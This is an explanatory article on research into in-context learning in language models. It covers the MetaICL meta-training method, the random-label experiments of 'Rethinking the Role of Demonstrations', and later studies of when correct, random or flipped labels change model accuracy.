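# MetaICL and the role of demonstrations: Hannaneh Hajishirzi's coauthored research on in-context learning

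## In-context learning and the MetaICL training method

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, with no update to the model's weights. A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text, so a user can turn it into a classifier by writing a text whose likeliest continuation is the answer. For film reviews, the prompt might be:

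```
The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. negative
A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. positive
I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
```

The model should continue with "positive". Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, which is one input with its label. The possible answers, here "positive" and "negative", form the label space. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only the review and perhaps an instruction. Unlike prompting with or without demonstrations, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training on labelled examples, usually producing a separate model for each task.

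Hannaneh Hajishirzi, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, coauthored two papers on in-context learning, both with Sewon Min as first author. In *MetaICL* (2021), Min, Mike Lewis, Luke Zettlemoyer and Hajishirzi trained a model to do in-context learning better. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues, with Hajishirzi sixth of seven authors, asked which parts of a demonstration matter.

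Both papers use two methods to choose an answer from the model's probabilities. Direct scoring picks the label y that is most probable given the input x, written P(y|x). Channel scoring picks the label that makes the input most probable, P(x|y). By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y)P(y), where P(y) is the probability of the label before the input is considered. In an invented example, a model gives a review a probability of 4 in a trillion after "It was great" and 1 in a trillion after "It was terrible". If both labels are equally likely beforehand, "great" gets a P(y|x) of 4/(4+1), or 0.8. If "terrible" has a prior probability of 0.9 and "great" 0.1, "great" gets only 0.4/(0.4+0.9), about 0.31, so direct scoring picks "terrible".

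Such biases affect direct scoring, but channel scoring excludes them by setting P(y) equal for all labels. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on eleven datasets in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, which Hajishirzi also coauthored. With demonstrations in the prompt, the best channel method beat the best direct method by 3.1 points in average accuracy and 7.2 points in worst-case accuracy.

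### How MetaICL works

An ordinary language model picks up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. MetaICL trains for it directly, through what its authors call meta-training: further training on many tasks, each presented as demonstrations followed by a test input. One training step goes like this:

1. Sample one task from the meta-training collection.
2. Sample k+1 labelled examples of that task.
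3. Concatenate them into one sequence, leaving off the last label: x_1, y_1, ..., x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}.
4. Adjust the weights to raise P(y_{k+1} | x_1, y_1, ..., x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}).

The training loss is computed only on the last label, and the first k examples serve as context. At test time, the model likewise receives k demonstrations of a new task plus an input, and returns the candidate label with the highest probability. The prompt contains only raw inputs and the label words from each dataset, with no instructions or hand-written templates.

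The channel variant swaps inputs and labels. The model is given y_1, x_1, ..., y_k, x_k, y_{k+1} and is trained to generate the input x_{k+1}. At test time, it computes the probability of the test input with each candidate label as y_{k+1} and picks the label that makes the input most probable.

Min and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a model with about 770 million parameters, with k = 16 demonstrations. Training took four and a half hours on eight graphics processors. They gathered 142 English datasets covering classification, question answering, paraphrase detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They split these in seven ways into meta-training tasks and test tasks, with no task in both groups of the same split. The seven splits include 52 distinct target tasks, each with a fixed set of candidate answers. For each target, the team drew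 five sets of 16 demonstrations and recorded the average and worst scores. The scores are accuracy or, for classification, macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight.

How much the "unseen" test tasks differ from the training tasks depends on the split. In the split closest to practical use, the model is trained on 61 high-resource tasks, those with at least 10,000 training examples, and tested on 26 low-resource ones. The datasets differ, but the types of task overlap. For example, both sets include several inference datasets. Four of the other splits are stricter and exclude the tested type of task from meta-training entirely.

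### What the results support

On the low-resource targets, Channel MetaICL averaged 49.1. Direct MetaICL averaged 43.3, barely above the 43.1 that GPT-2 Large reached with channel scoring and no meta-training. Multi-task zero-shot training, which uses the same 61 tasks but no demonstrations, averaged 35.6, and fine-tuning on each target averaged 46.4.

Channel MetaICL combines meta-training with a different scoring rule. GPT-2 Large with demonstrations and direct scoring scored 38.2. Changing only the scoring rule added 4.9 points, meta-training alone added 5.1, and the two together added 10.9. So a good part of Channel MetaICL's lead over ordinary in-context learning comes from a scoring rule that anyone can apply without training.

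The fine-tuning comparison also favors MetaICL more than the abstract's wording suggests. The abstract describes the other models as "fully finetuned on the target task", but they were trained on the same 16 examples that MetaICL had in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 16 examples gives weak and erratic results, with a worst-case average of 40.0, compared with 46.8 for Channel MetaICL. When the team meta-trained first and then fine-tuned on the 16 examples, the average rose to 52.0, higher than with either method alone.

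Results on the other splits support the headline claims less strongly. The table gives average scores on all target tasks. GPT-J, which had no meta-training, has 6 billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as GPT-2 Large.

| Meta-training → target tasks | GPT-2 Large, channel | Direct MetaICL | Channel MetaICL | GPT-J, channel | Fine-tuning, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource → low-resource | 43.1 | 43.3 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 46.4 |
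| Classification → classification | 46.3 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 50.7 |
| Other → classification | 46.3 | 38.1 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 50.7 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.8 | 46.0 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Other → question answering | 40.8 | 38.5 | 41.9 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Other → inference | 39.9 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| Other → paraphrase | 45.4 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

Min and colleagues write that both versions of MetaICL "consistently outperform a range of strong baselines". Channel MetaICL beats the untrained GPT-2 Large with channel scoring in all seven rows, by 1 to 15 points, but direct MetaICL falls below that baseline in four. Comparing direct MetaICL with the untrained model under direct scoring doesn't support the claim either. Direct MetaICL gained 0.7 points on classification and lost 1.6 on question answering, each after training on other tasks, and lost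 0.6 on paraphrase. In all three cases meta-training had left out the type of task under test, which is where a general skill at using demonstrations ought to show most clearly. Inference is the exception, with a gain of 15 points.

The evidence for the claim about larger models is also mixed. GPT-J beats both versions of MetaICL in four of the seven rows. On classification the margin is under a point, so "matches" is fair. On question answering after training on other tasks, the margin is about five points, and GPT-J scores even higher on question answering with direct scoring, at 50.8. But MetaICL, at an eighth of GPT-J's size, leads in the other three rows, by more than seven points on inference. None of these systems is strong in absolute terms. Random guessing would score about 36 on the classification targets.

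### Which ingredients matter

More meta-training tasks helped on average, but the choice of tasks also mattered. The team compared two sets of 13 tasks, one spread across many types and the other limited to sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification. Direct MetaICL averaged 45.6 with the diverse set and 38.8 with the narrow one, barely above the 38.2 of the model without meta-training. The gap was smaller for channel MetaICL, which averaged 47.2 with the diverse set and 45.3 with the narrow one. But direct MetaICL did better with 13 diverse tasks than with all 61. Scores varied widely between random choices of tasks, so this result may be due to one lucky set.

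Written instructions complemented demonstrations. On a smaller group of 12 target tasks, Channel MetaICL scored 42.2 without instructions and 46.9 when the team added all the available ones, about eight per training task. Multi-task zero-shot training with the same instructions reached only 37.1, less than direct MetaICL without any (40.4). But GPT-2 Large with direct scoring and no meta-training rose from 34.5 to 45.2 when its prompt included both demonstrations and an instruction, which is above direct MetaICL with instructions (43.2) and not far below Channel MetaICL with them.

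In a test reported in the appendix, the team replaced label words such as "positive" with random English words, so that the model could infer the task only from how inputs and labels were paired. Direct MetaICL's classification score fell from 43.4 to 30.1, below chance. When the team repeated meta-training with new random words at every step, the score on random-word labels recovered to 43.5, but the score with the original words fell to 40.7. Standard MetaICL evidently relied on the meaning of the label words, which fits the later finding by Min and colleagues that assigning labels at random in the demonstrations lowered its score by less than one point.

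The authors name three limits. Long prompts make the method slower, and the zero-shot alternative was about four times as efficient at test time. They meta-trained only models of modest size. Every target task offered a list of candidate answers, so they did not test free-form writing.

### What became of training on demonstrations

The main alternative was instruction tuning, which further trains a model on many tasks described in ordinary language. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applied it to a model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. Even after this training, demonstrations raised FLAN's score on one inference dataset, CB, from 64.1 to 82.6, though they lowered it on another, ANLI R1, from 47.7 to 44.2.

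Developers soon tried to combine the two kinds of training, with mixed results. Meta's *OPT-IML* (2022) describes instruction tuning of a 30-billion-parameter model with a varying number of demonstrations in the training prompts. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by up to 2.7 points when the test prompt held five demonstrations, but performance fell on tasks that required the model to write an answer. With the original MetaICL loss, the five-demonstration score on reasoning tasks dropped from 18.3 to between 3 and 5, because the model gave short answers even when the demonstrations included reasoning. The developers left the technique out of their final models. The formatting may be more to blame than the technique itself. The developers found signs that the model had overfitted to the blank lines between demonstrations, and changing those separators at test time recovered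 much of the lost performance.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues at Google (2023) got a much better result from mixing prompts with and without demonstrations. Making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot (with demonstrations) improved zero-shot performance, and removing all the few-shot prompts lowered the few-shot MMLU score from 52.4 to 38.7. They also trained on inverted tasks, in which the model receives the answer and must produce the question, a method they trace partly to MetaICL's channel variant. This made a large difference on new tasks but none on familiar ones. The two teams used different architectures, and *OPT-IML* suggests that encoder-decoder models, the type Longpre and colleagues trained, may gain more from demonstrations in training.

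Symbol tuning is closely related to the random-word experiment. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models of up to 540 billion parameters on demonstrations whose labels were arbitrary words, numbers or strings. Accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points on prompts with neither instructions nor meaningful labels, but the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, lost 6 to 7 points on prompts with ordinary labels. Symbol tuning also restored some of the ability to follow flipped labels that the models had lost during instruction tuning.

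By 2025 the original motive had weakened. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, observe that instruction-tuned models now do many standard tasks better zero-shot than untuned models do with demonstrations. Demonstrations are still useful for tasks that no general instruction can settle, such as predicting one person's opinions from a few of their earlier answers. They call the ability to adapt to such examples in-context steerability, and found that instruction tuning harms it, with accuracy falling significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rising in 7. On ordinary capability tests with demonstrations, accuracy fell in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

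Their remedy resembles MetaICL, except that the loss covers every output in the sequence instead of only the last. When they went back to a last-output loss on the same data, accuracy with demonstrations barely changed, but with zero-shot prompts the average number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts fell from 36.7 to 17.1. This makes sense because a model trained only on the last output is never trained to answer without examples. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) uses the same training to predict how individual raters will label a text, with an average of 16 to 35 of each rater's past labels in the prompt.

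Other researchers have adapted the format. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, cite MetaICL among their inspirations and meta-train an image classifier on many small datasets. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, don't aim for one model for all tasks. They fine-tune on prompts full of demonstrations from a single target task and keep demonstrations in the prompt at test time. With 30 labelled examples for each of 23 hard reasoning tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3% this way, compared with 64.6% for in-context learning alone and 62.6% for plain fine-tuning. This is consistent with MetaICL's earlier results, in which meta-training followed by fine-tuning beat either one alone on the low-resource split.

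Recent evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can still weaken the ability. In an experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a model's steerability score towards either side of an issue fell from 88% to 0.9% after three passes of fine-tuning towards one side. The loss was much smaller when the model wrote free text, where average steerability fell from 6.28 to 5.85.

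## The random-label experiments

In MetaICL's random-word test, the label words lost their meaning but still matched the inputs consistently. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues instead kept the real label words and broke their match with the inputs. They compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing 16 demonstrations, each paired with either its correct label from the dataset (the gold label) or a label drawn uniformly at random from the label space. In multiple-choice tasks, the random label was one of the answer options, as a Stanford AI Lab blog post explains.

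An ordinary classifier trained on randomly labelled data would learn nothing useful, because the labels don't depend on the inputs. If a language model learned from its demonstrations in the same way, randomizing their labels should remove their benefit.

### Models and datasets

The team used six language models. GPT-2 Large, MetaICL and GPT-J had also appeared in the MetaICL paper. The other three were two fairseq models, with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the base version of GPT-3, without instruction tuning, which the authors assumed had 175 billion. They ran each model with both direct and channel scoring and counted each combination separately, which is how their abstract arrives at "12 models".

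The 26 datasets are the low-resource target tasks from the MetaICL experiments, with the same demonstrations and measures. Sixteen are classification tasks, covering sentiment, paraphrase detection, inference and hate speech. Seven of these are hate-speech datasets, so they make up nearly half of the classification average. The other ten are multiple-choice tasks in question answering and sentence completion. Because of limited resources, the team ran GPT-3 and the 13-billion-parameter model on only six datasets, three of each type, with three draws of demonstrations instead of five. There is therefore much less data to show that the result holds for very large models than for small ones.

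### Random labels and wrong labels

Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels generally still beat zero-shot prompts. MetaICL lost the least, 0.1 to 0.9 points according to the main text, but the appendix gives a loss of 1.9 points for Channel MetaICL in classification, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

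Some of the small losses in accuracy mean little. With direct scoring, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model did no better than random guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not be expected to lower their accuracy there. The larger fairseq model with channel scoring classified more accurately without demonstrations than with correctly labeled ones. The authors point out these exceptions and give them less weight.

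Random labels are also often correct. With two possible labels, a random draw is right half the time, so on average 8 of the 16 demonstrations get a correct label. About four prompts in five will have between 6 and 10 correct labels, and only one in 65,536 will have none. With three labels the average is about 5.3, and with four answer options it is 4. These averages hold even when one label is much more common than the others. In the two-label case, the correct and incorrect pairs cancel out on average, so the prompt gives no reliable evidence for the right rule or its reverse.

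The team also tried drawing random labels in proportion to how often each occurs in the training data. This shrank the drop in classification performance from 1.9 to 1.3 points for Channel MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J with channel scoring. Part of the improvement may come from having more correct labels. If 80% of a dataset has one label and 20% has the other, a proportional draw is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

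To test labels that really are wrong, Min and colleagues varied the share of correct labels from 100% down to 0% on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets. They used channel scoring for classification and direct scoring for multiple choice. In the all-wrong condition, every demonstration had a label chosen at random from the incorrect ones. The authors report how much of the benefit of demonstrations survived, which is:

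(score with wrong labels − zero-shot score) / (score with gold labels − zero-shot score)

With random labels, MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still did better than with no demonstrations.

GPT-J's performance loss with all-wrong labels is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore the input-label mapping, the rule that says which label belongs to which input. Three of the five classification datasets have only two labels, so getting every label wrong means swapping them, as when "hate" becomes "non-hate" and vice versa. Such a prompt demonstrates a consistent but backwards rule, and a model that followed it fully would score below chance. GPT-J didn't go that far, but it did respond to the pairing. Its average loss with random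 labels, 5.0 points over all 16 classification datasets, is about half its loss with all-wrong labels. This is roughly what we would expect if accuracy fell steadily as more labels became wrong, though the two figures cover different sets of data. For a model like this, the random-label test captures only part of the damage that bad labels can do.

The finding held when the team changed other parts of the setup. With 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points, except in classification with four demonstrations, where the loss was 4.4 points, which the team attributed to high variance. Scores barely rose beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were gold or random. The team suggests that a large labelled set is useful mainly for teaching the input-label mapping, while a handful of examples is enough to show everything else. In classification, though,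 they varied the number of demonstrations only for Channel MetaICL, which was already among the models least affected by random labels. Hand-written templates, which turn the raw input into a question such as "True or False?", didn't change the pattern either.

Someone with no labelled data can therefore get close to the accuracy of correctly labelled demonstrations by attaching random labels to unlabelled inputs. "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" concludes that zero-shot performance is much better than researchers had thought. However, this method requires typical inputs for the task, which an ordinary zero-shot prompt doesn't.

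### Four aspects of a demonstration

If correct labels add so little, something else in the demonstrations must account for most of the gain. Min and colleagues distinguish four aspects: the input-label mapping, the input distribution (the kind of text the inputs come from), the label space, and the format, meaning only the pairing of inputs with labels, whatever they are.

They illustrate the variants with a financial news dataset whose labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The table shows one demonstration from each kind of prompt.

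| Variant | Input | Label | Aspects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | neutral | All four |
| Random labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | negative | Input distribution, label space, format |
| Outside text, random labels | Many accompanying marketing claims of cannabis products are often well-meaning. | negative | Label space, format |
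| Random English words | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | wave | Input distribution, format |
| Inputs only | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | (none) | Input distribution |
| Labels only | (none) | neutral | Label space |

The team ran these variants on MetaICL and GPT-J, each with direct and channel scoring, using the same nine datasets as in the all-wrong test.

To test the effect of input distribution, the team replaced the task's own inputs with random sentences from a web news corpus, matched in length to the test input, and kept the random labels. Scores for Channel MetaICL and for GPT-J with either scoring method were 3 to 16 points lower than with random labels on the original inputs. In multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse than with no demonstrations. Direct MetaICL's scores hardly changed. The team thinks familiar text helps because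 it brings the task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which a model predicts text that resembles what came before it.

To test the role of the label space, the team kept the original inputs but replaced the labels with random English words. They drew as many words as there were labels and paired them with inputs at random. Unlike in the MetaICL paper's random-word test, no consistent rule linked the words to the inputs. With direct scoring, scores were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the real label space, while with channel scoring they fell by at most 2 points and sometimes rose. Direct scores dropped even in multiple choice, where the answers change from question to question. The team suggests that the options still have something in common, since in one science dataset, for example, they tend to be objects such as bolts or screws.

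To test whether the pairing of inputs and labels matters, the team gave the models only the inputs or only the labels. Both variants scored close to the zero-shot prompt or below it. Keeping the pairs but replacing one half with irrelevant text worked far better. When the prompt paired outside sentences with random labels, Direct MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit of gold demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. With channel scoring, pairing real inputs with random English words preserved 82% of the benefit for MetaICL and 87% for GPT-J in classification, and 86% and 75%, respectively, in multiple choice. In all these cases, removing the irrelevant half of each pair significantly reduced performance. According to the team, this is because a series of pairs prompts the model to continue the pattern and complete the last one.

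Two further variants show that having input-label pairs isn't enough. When the team labeled every demonstration "answer", scores were consistently lower than with random English words as labels. Repeating the test input in every demonstration, with a random label each time, performed worse than most other variants. The team suspects that text repeated in every pair acts as a separator between examples, which changes the format.

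Repeating a real label can lower accuracy more. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) replicated the random-label result on newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, then gave all eight demonstrations the same label and tested inputs whose correct label was the other one. In a task with the labels "dog" and "cat", accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. The demonstrations therefore have to represent the label space, even if the individual labels are wrong.

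### Why direct and channel scoring respond differently

With direct scoring, the model has to produce the label. Demonstrations labeled "positive", "neutral" and "negative" show it which words belong in that position, while demonstrations labeled with unrelated words such as "wave" and "unanimity" don't. The demonstrations must also change the relative scores of the valid labels. Ruling out invalid answers can't explain all of the benefit, because the method scores only the task's real labels, even in a zero-shot prompt.

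With channel scoring, the model never has to generate a label, and the candidate label appears directly before the test input whatever the demonstrations contain. Replacing the demonstration labels with random words therefore does little harm. The input text in the demonstrations matters more, since the model must predict every word of the test input, which is a similar kind of sentence.

This account is plausible but incomplete. If financial demonstrations raised the probability of a financial sentence equally after every label, the ranking of the labels would not change. The demonstrations must also strengthen the connection between the label and the text that follows it, and the experiments don't show how. Outside text also hurt GPT-J with direct scoring, so the effect isn't limited to the other scoring method.

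The scoring method may also affect how much correct labels matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reanalysis of these experiments, reports that channel scoring is on average less sensitive to wrong labels. It suggests that when a model generates longer text, its predictions depend more on pretraining and less on the prompt. In the original experiments, however, GPT-J with channel scoring lost 5.0 points in classification, the top of the reported range. With direct scoring, GPT-J was too close to guessing on many of these datasets to lose much.

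### What meta-training changes

MetaICL showed the same patterns more strongly than the other models. The input-label mapping made little difference for either Direct or Channel MetaICL. The input distribution also mattered little for Direct MetaICL, as did the label space for Channel MetaICL. The mapping's small effect is awkward for a method meant to teach a model to learn from demonstrations, because the mapping is what defines a new task.

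"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" hypothesizes that meta-training encourages a model to rely on the easiest cues and ignore the rest. Under this hypothesis, the format is easy to use and the input-label mapping is hard, and information about the kind of text a model must generate is easier to use than information about the text it is given. That would explain why Direct MetaICL, whose training loss covers only labels, depends on the label space, while Channel MetaICL, whose loss covers only inputs, depends on the input distribution.

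In the earlier random-word experiment by Min and colleagues, meta-training on random-word labels made Direct MetaICL much better at tasks labelled that way. This offers some support for the idea that a small model can learn to use the pairing of inputs and labels when training gives it no easier way to predict the label. Ordinary labels such as "positive" usually do give it an easier way, because the model can connect the word to the text without looking at how the demonstrations use it.

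The hypothesis remains largely untested, and *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* describes the reasoning behind it as intuition. For the input distribution, label space and format, the paper compares MetaICL only with GPT-J, a much larger model with different pretraining, so some of the difference could come from size or pretraining data. GPT-2 Large, the same model before meta-training, would have been the natural comparison.

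### Limits stated by the authors

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The largest drop from random labels was nearly 14 points, for GPT-J on the financial-news dataset that the authors use to illustrate their method. Some hate-speech datasets also had sizeable gaps. The authors acknowledge that flipped labels can lower classification scores substantially, and leave open which tasks depend on correct labels. Later researchers have kept this qualification; *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes the effect of random labels as only "sometimes" limited.

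All the tasks come from established natural-language benchmarks, and Min and colleagues expect correct labels to matter more on artificial tasks. In a reply to reviewers, they wrote that they expect the result to hold only where the model has already learned something in pretraining about which labels go with which inputs. For problems unlikely to appear in the pretraining data, they suggest collecting labelled examples and fine-tuning.

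They also tested only tasks with a fixed list of candidate answers. They guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary for free-form generation too, but that experiment is harder to design. A random label is still a valid label, but a random string in place of a summary or translation is both wrong for the input and unlike any real output, so the score would fall for two reasons. In related work they cite, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) studied demonstrations that include written reasoning. Swapping in another example's reasoning hurt performance significantly, but inserting wrong equations did less harm than expected.

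One way around the design problem is to shuffle real outputs among the demonstrations, so that each input is paired with the output of another. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) applies this to two models that take audio as input. Shuffling left their accuracy at recognizing emotions about the same but made their speech transcription noticeably worse.

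## When correct labels matter

According to *When Demonstrations Fail*, transcription gets worse because mismatched examples can show a model what a transcript looks like, but not how to get from the sounds to the right words. Shuffling did not change how often the two audio models kept to the required output format. A transcript can be almost any string of words, whereas in emotion recognition the model only has to choose from a short list of familiar labels. But other experiments have found that correct labels can matter a great deal in tasks of that kind too.

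### The task and the measure

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Yoo and colleagues reran the random-label test on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They kept the number of demonstrations at 16, but relied mostly on direct scoring and measured accuracy instead of the macro-F1 that Min and colleagues had used.

They summarized the results in two numbers. The first, sensitivity, is the slope β1 of a straight line fitted to accuracy as the share s of correct labels changes:

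accuracy = β0 + β1 × s

The average slope was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about three points for every additional 10% of labels that were wrong, and by about 31 points when all of them were wrong. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the highest being for a hate-speech dataset.

The second number is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER. It gives the share of the benefit of demonstrations that disappears when random labels replace gold ones:

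GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they require, GPT-J scored 49.24% with gold labels, 28.08% with random labels and 21.60% with no demonstrations. GLER is therefore (49.24 − 28.08) / (49.24 − 21.60), or about 0.77, so random labels preserved only about 23% of the benefit of demonstrations with gold labels.

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with direct scoring, in percent. For the last column, the team randomly shuffled the gold labels among the 16 demonstrations, which breaks the pairing of inputs and labels but keeps each label's frequency the same. The average covers 16 datasets because the paper's figures for the seventeenth duplicate those for the medical questions.

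| Dataset | No demonstrations | Gold labels | Random labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| Question types (TREC) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| Hate speech on a forum | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 |
| Hate speech about race | 32.2 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Medical question pairs | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 41.6 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 56.7 |

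On average, random labels removed nearly all the benefit of demonstrations. On film reviews, GPT-J did much worse with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none. This result is fairly easy to interpret because positive and negative reviews are about equally common.

The hate-speech results are weaker evidence than their steep slopes suggest. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both scored exactly 89.49% on the forum posts without demonstrations, apparently by giving every post the most common label. Gold labels lowered GPT-J's score, and shuffled labels recovered most of the loss. Random labels hurt performance here partly because they make rare labels look common, regardless of the inputs they are paired with. GLER is also unreliable on this dataset. Gold labels did worse than no demonstrations, so the ratio is negative and becomes 0 when clipped to the paper's range of 0 to 1, even though the slope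 is among the steepest.

To control for label proportions, Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on imbalanced datasets, using each label equally often in the demonstrations. The average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label proportions don't account for the whole effect.

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement with the original paper. Over the same 16 datasets, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 18.7 points but its macro-F1 by only 13.1. The smaller drop is still more than double 5 points, the top of the range that Min and colleagues reported. The two teams also formatted prompts slightly differently, and Yoo and colleagues did not adjust scores for label length.

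Min and colleagues replied to an early version of this reanalysis in the final version of their paper. They conceded the effect of flipped labels, but pointed out that the early version had estimated the effect of random labels by interpolating from runs with flipped ones, whereas they had drawn labels at random. That objection doesn't apply to the table above, because the later version of the reanalysis includes runs with randomly drawn labels.

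When labels made little difference, it was often because the model could barely do the task. On datasets with slopes below 0.1, accuracy tended to be close to random guessing even with gold labels. GPT-J, for example, scored 50.9% on medical question pairs, a task with two possible answers. For their later tests, Yoo and colleagues mostly used eight datasets whose tasks the models could do. On these, sensitivity rose with the number of demonstrations and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail.

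Accuracy can also hide the effect of labels, because it ignores how confident a model is. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives the right one a probability of 0.95 after demonstrations with gold labels and 0.6 after demonstrations with random labels. It answers correctly both times, but the log likelihood (the natural logarithm of that probability) falls from −0.05 to −0.51.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) used this measure in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* to test Falcon and LLaMA models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, adding demonstrations until the prompt was full. Random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, on all nine tasks, by between 0.04 and 0.80. Smaller models also almost always did worse with random labels on the tasks where they had beaten a guessing baseline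 with correct ones.

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the effect looked so small in 2022. Min and colleagues did not measure confidence, used only 16 demonstrations, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which performance may have been close to guessing. The criticism about the number of demonstrations is a little unfair, since Min and colleagues did vary that number in a smaller test and did not find that the effect grew.

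Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, which was to identify the sender of private messages between two of the paper's authors. Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon with 7 billion parameters beat random guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved as they received more demonstrations. A model may have learned in pretraining how writing styles differ in general, but it could only have learned which style belonged to which author from the labels in the prompt. Min and colleagues had suggested that in-context learning may not work when the model hasn't already captured a task's input-label mapping, but here it worked at least in part.

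### Model size and training

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give a model a consistent rule to follow. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues used flipped labels to test whether demonstrations can override what a model already associates with a word such as "positive". They gave each model 16 demonstrations per label on six datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels.

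OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with no labels flipped and 22.5% with all of them flipped. A model that reversed all its answers would have scored 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 reversed most of them. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above chance even when every label was flipped. GPT-3, assumed to have 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance. The paper therefore groups it with the small models, which suggests that size was not the only factor.

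They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that models could infer the task only from how the labels were paired with the inputs. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On an inference dataset, Google's PaLM performed at about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning from the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but worse at following flipped labels. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never dropped below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have improved the models' ability to learn a new mapping but strengthened the influence of familiar words even more. This may depend on the kind of tuning, because text-davinci-002 comes from a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow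 instructions.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models don't respond to flipped labels. The models they tested learned flipped labels to some extent, but predicted them with less confidence than ordinary labels. Confidence levelled off before the prompt was full, so more demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once it had seen many demonstrations. Models learned neutral labels, such as A and B, faster than flipped labels and slower than ordinary ones.

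The position of the demonstrations also mattered. Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or the reverse. After equal numbers of demonstrations of each kind, predictions leaned towards whichever labelling had come last.

Newer small models respond to wrong labels more than the 2023 results suggest. In October 2025, Wang, Tse and Zhu, in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the random-label test on seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them not standard transformers. Accuracy on 16 of the original datasets varied with the share of correct labels, which they note contradicts the 2022 finding.

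With the labels flipped consistently and answers graded by the flipped rule, all seven models did better with demonstrations than without. This is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. A model that knows the labels' ordinary meanings starts with a low score under the flipped rule, so it can improve just by becoming less sure of its usual answer.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, November 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.3% accuracy over eight tasks when the labels were correct and 52.8% when they were consistently changed. On film reviews, the base version of the same model dropped from 91.9% to 37.4%, though it still scored 78.5% with only one flipped demonstration.

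According to the paper's subtitle, small models "cannot flip their labels", but this small model followed the flipped labels in about 63% of its answers on film reviews. The subtitle's claim is based on the paper's "override rate", which counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero by definition.

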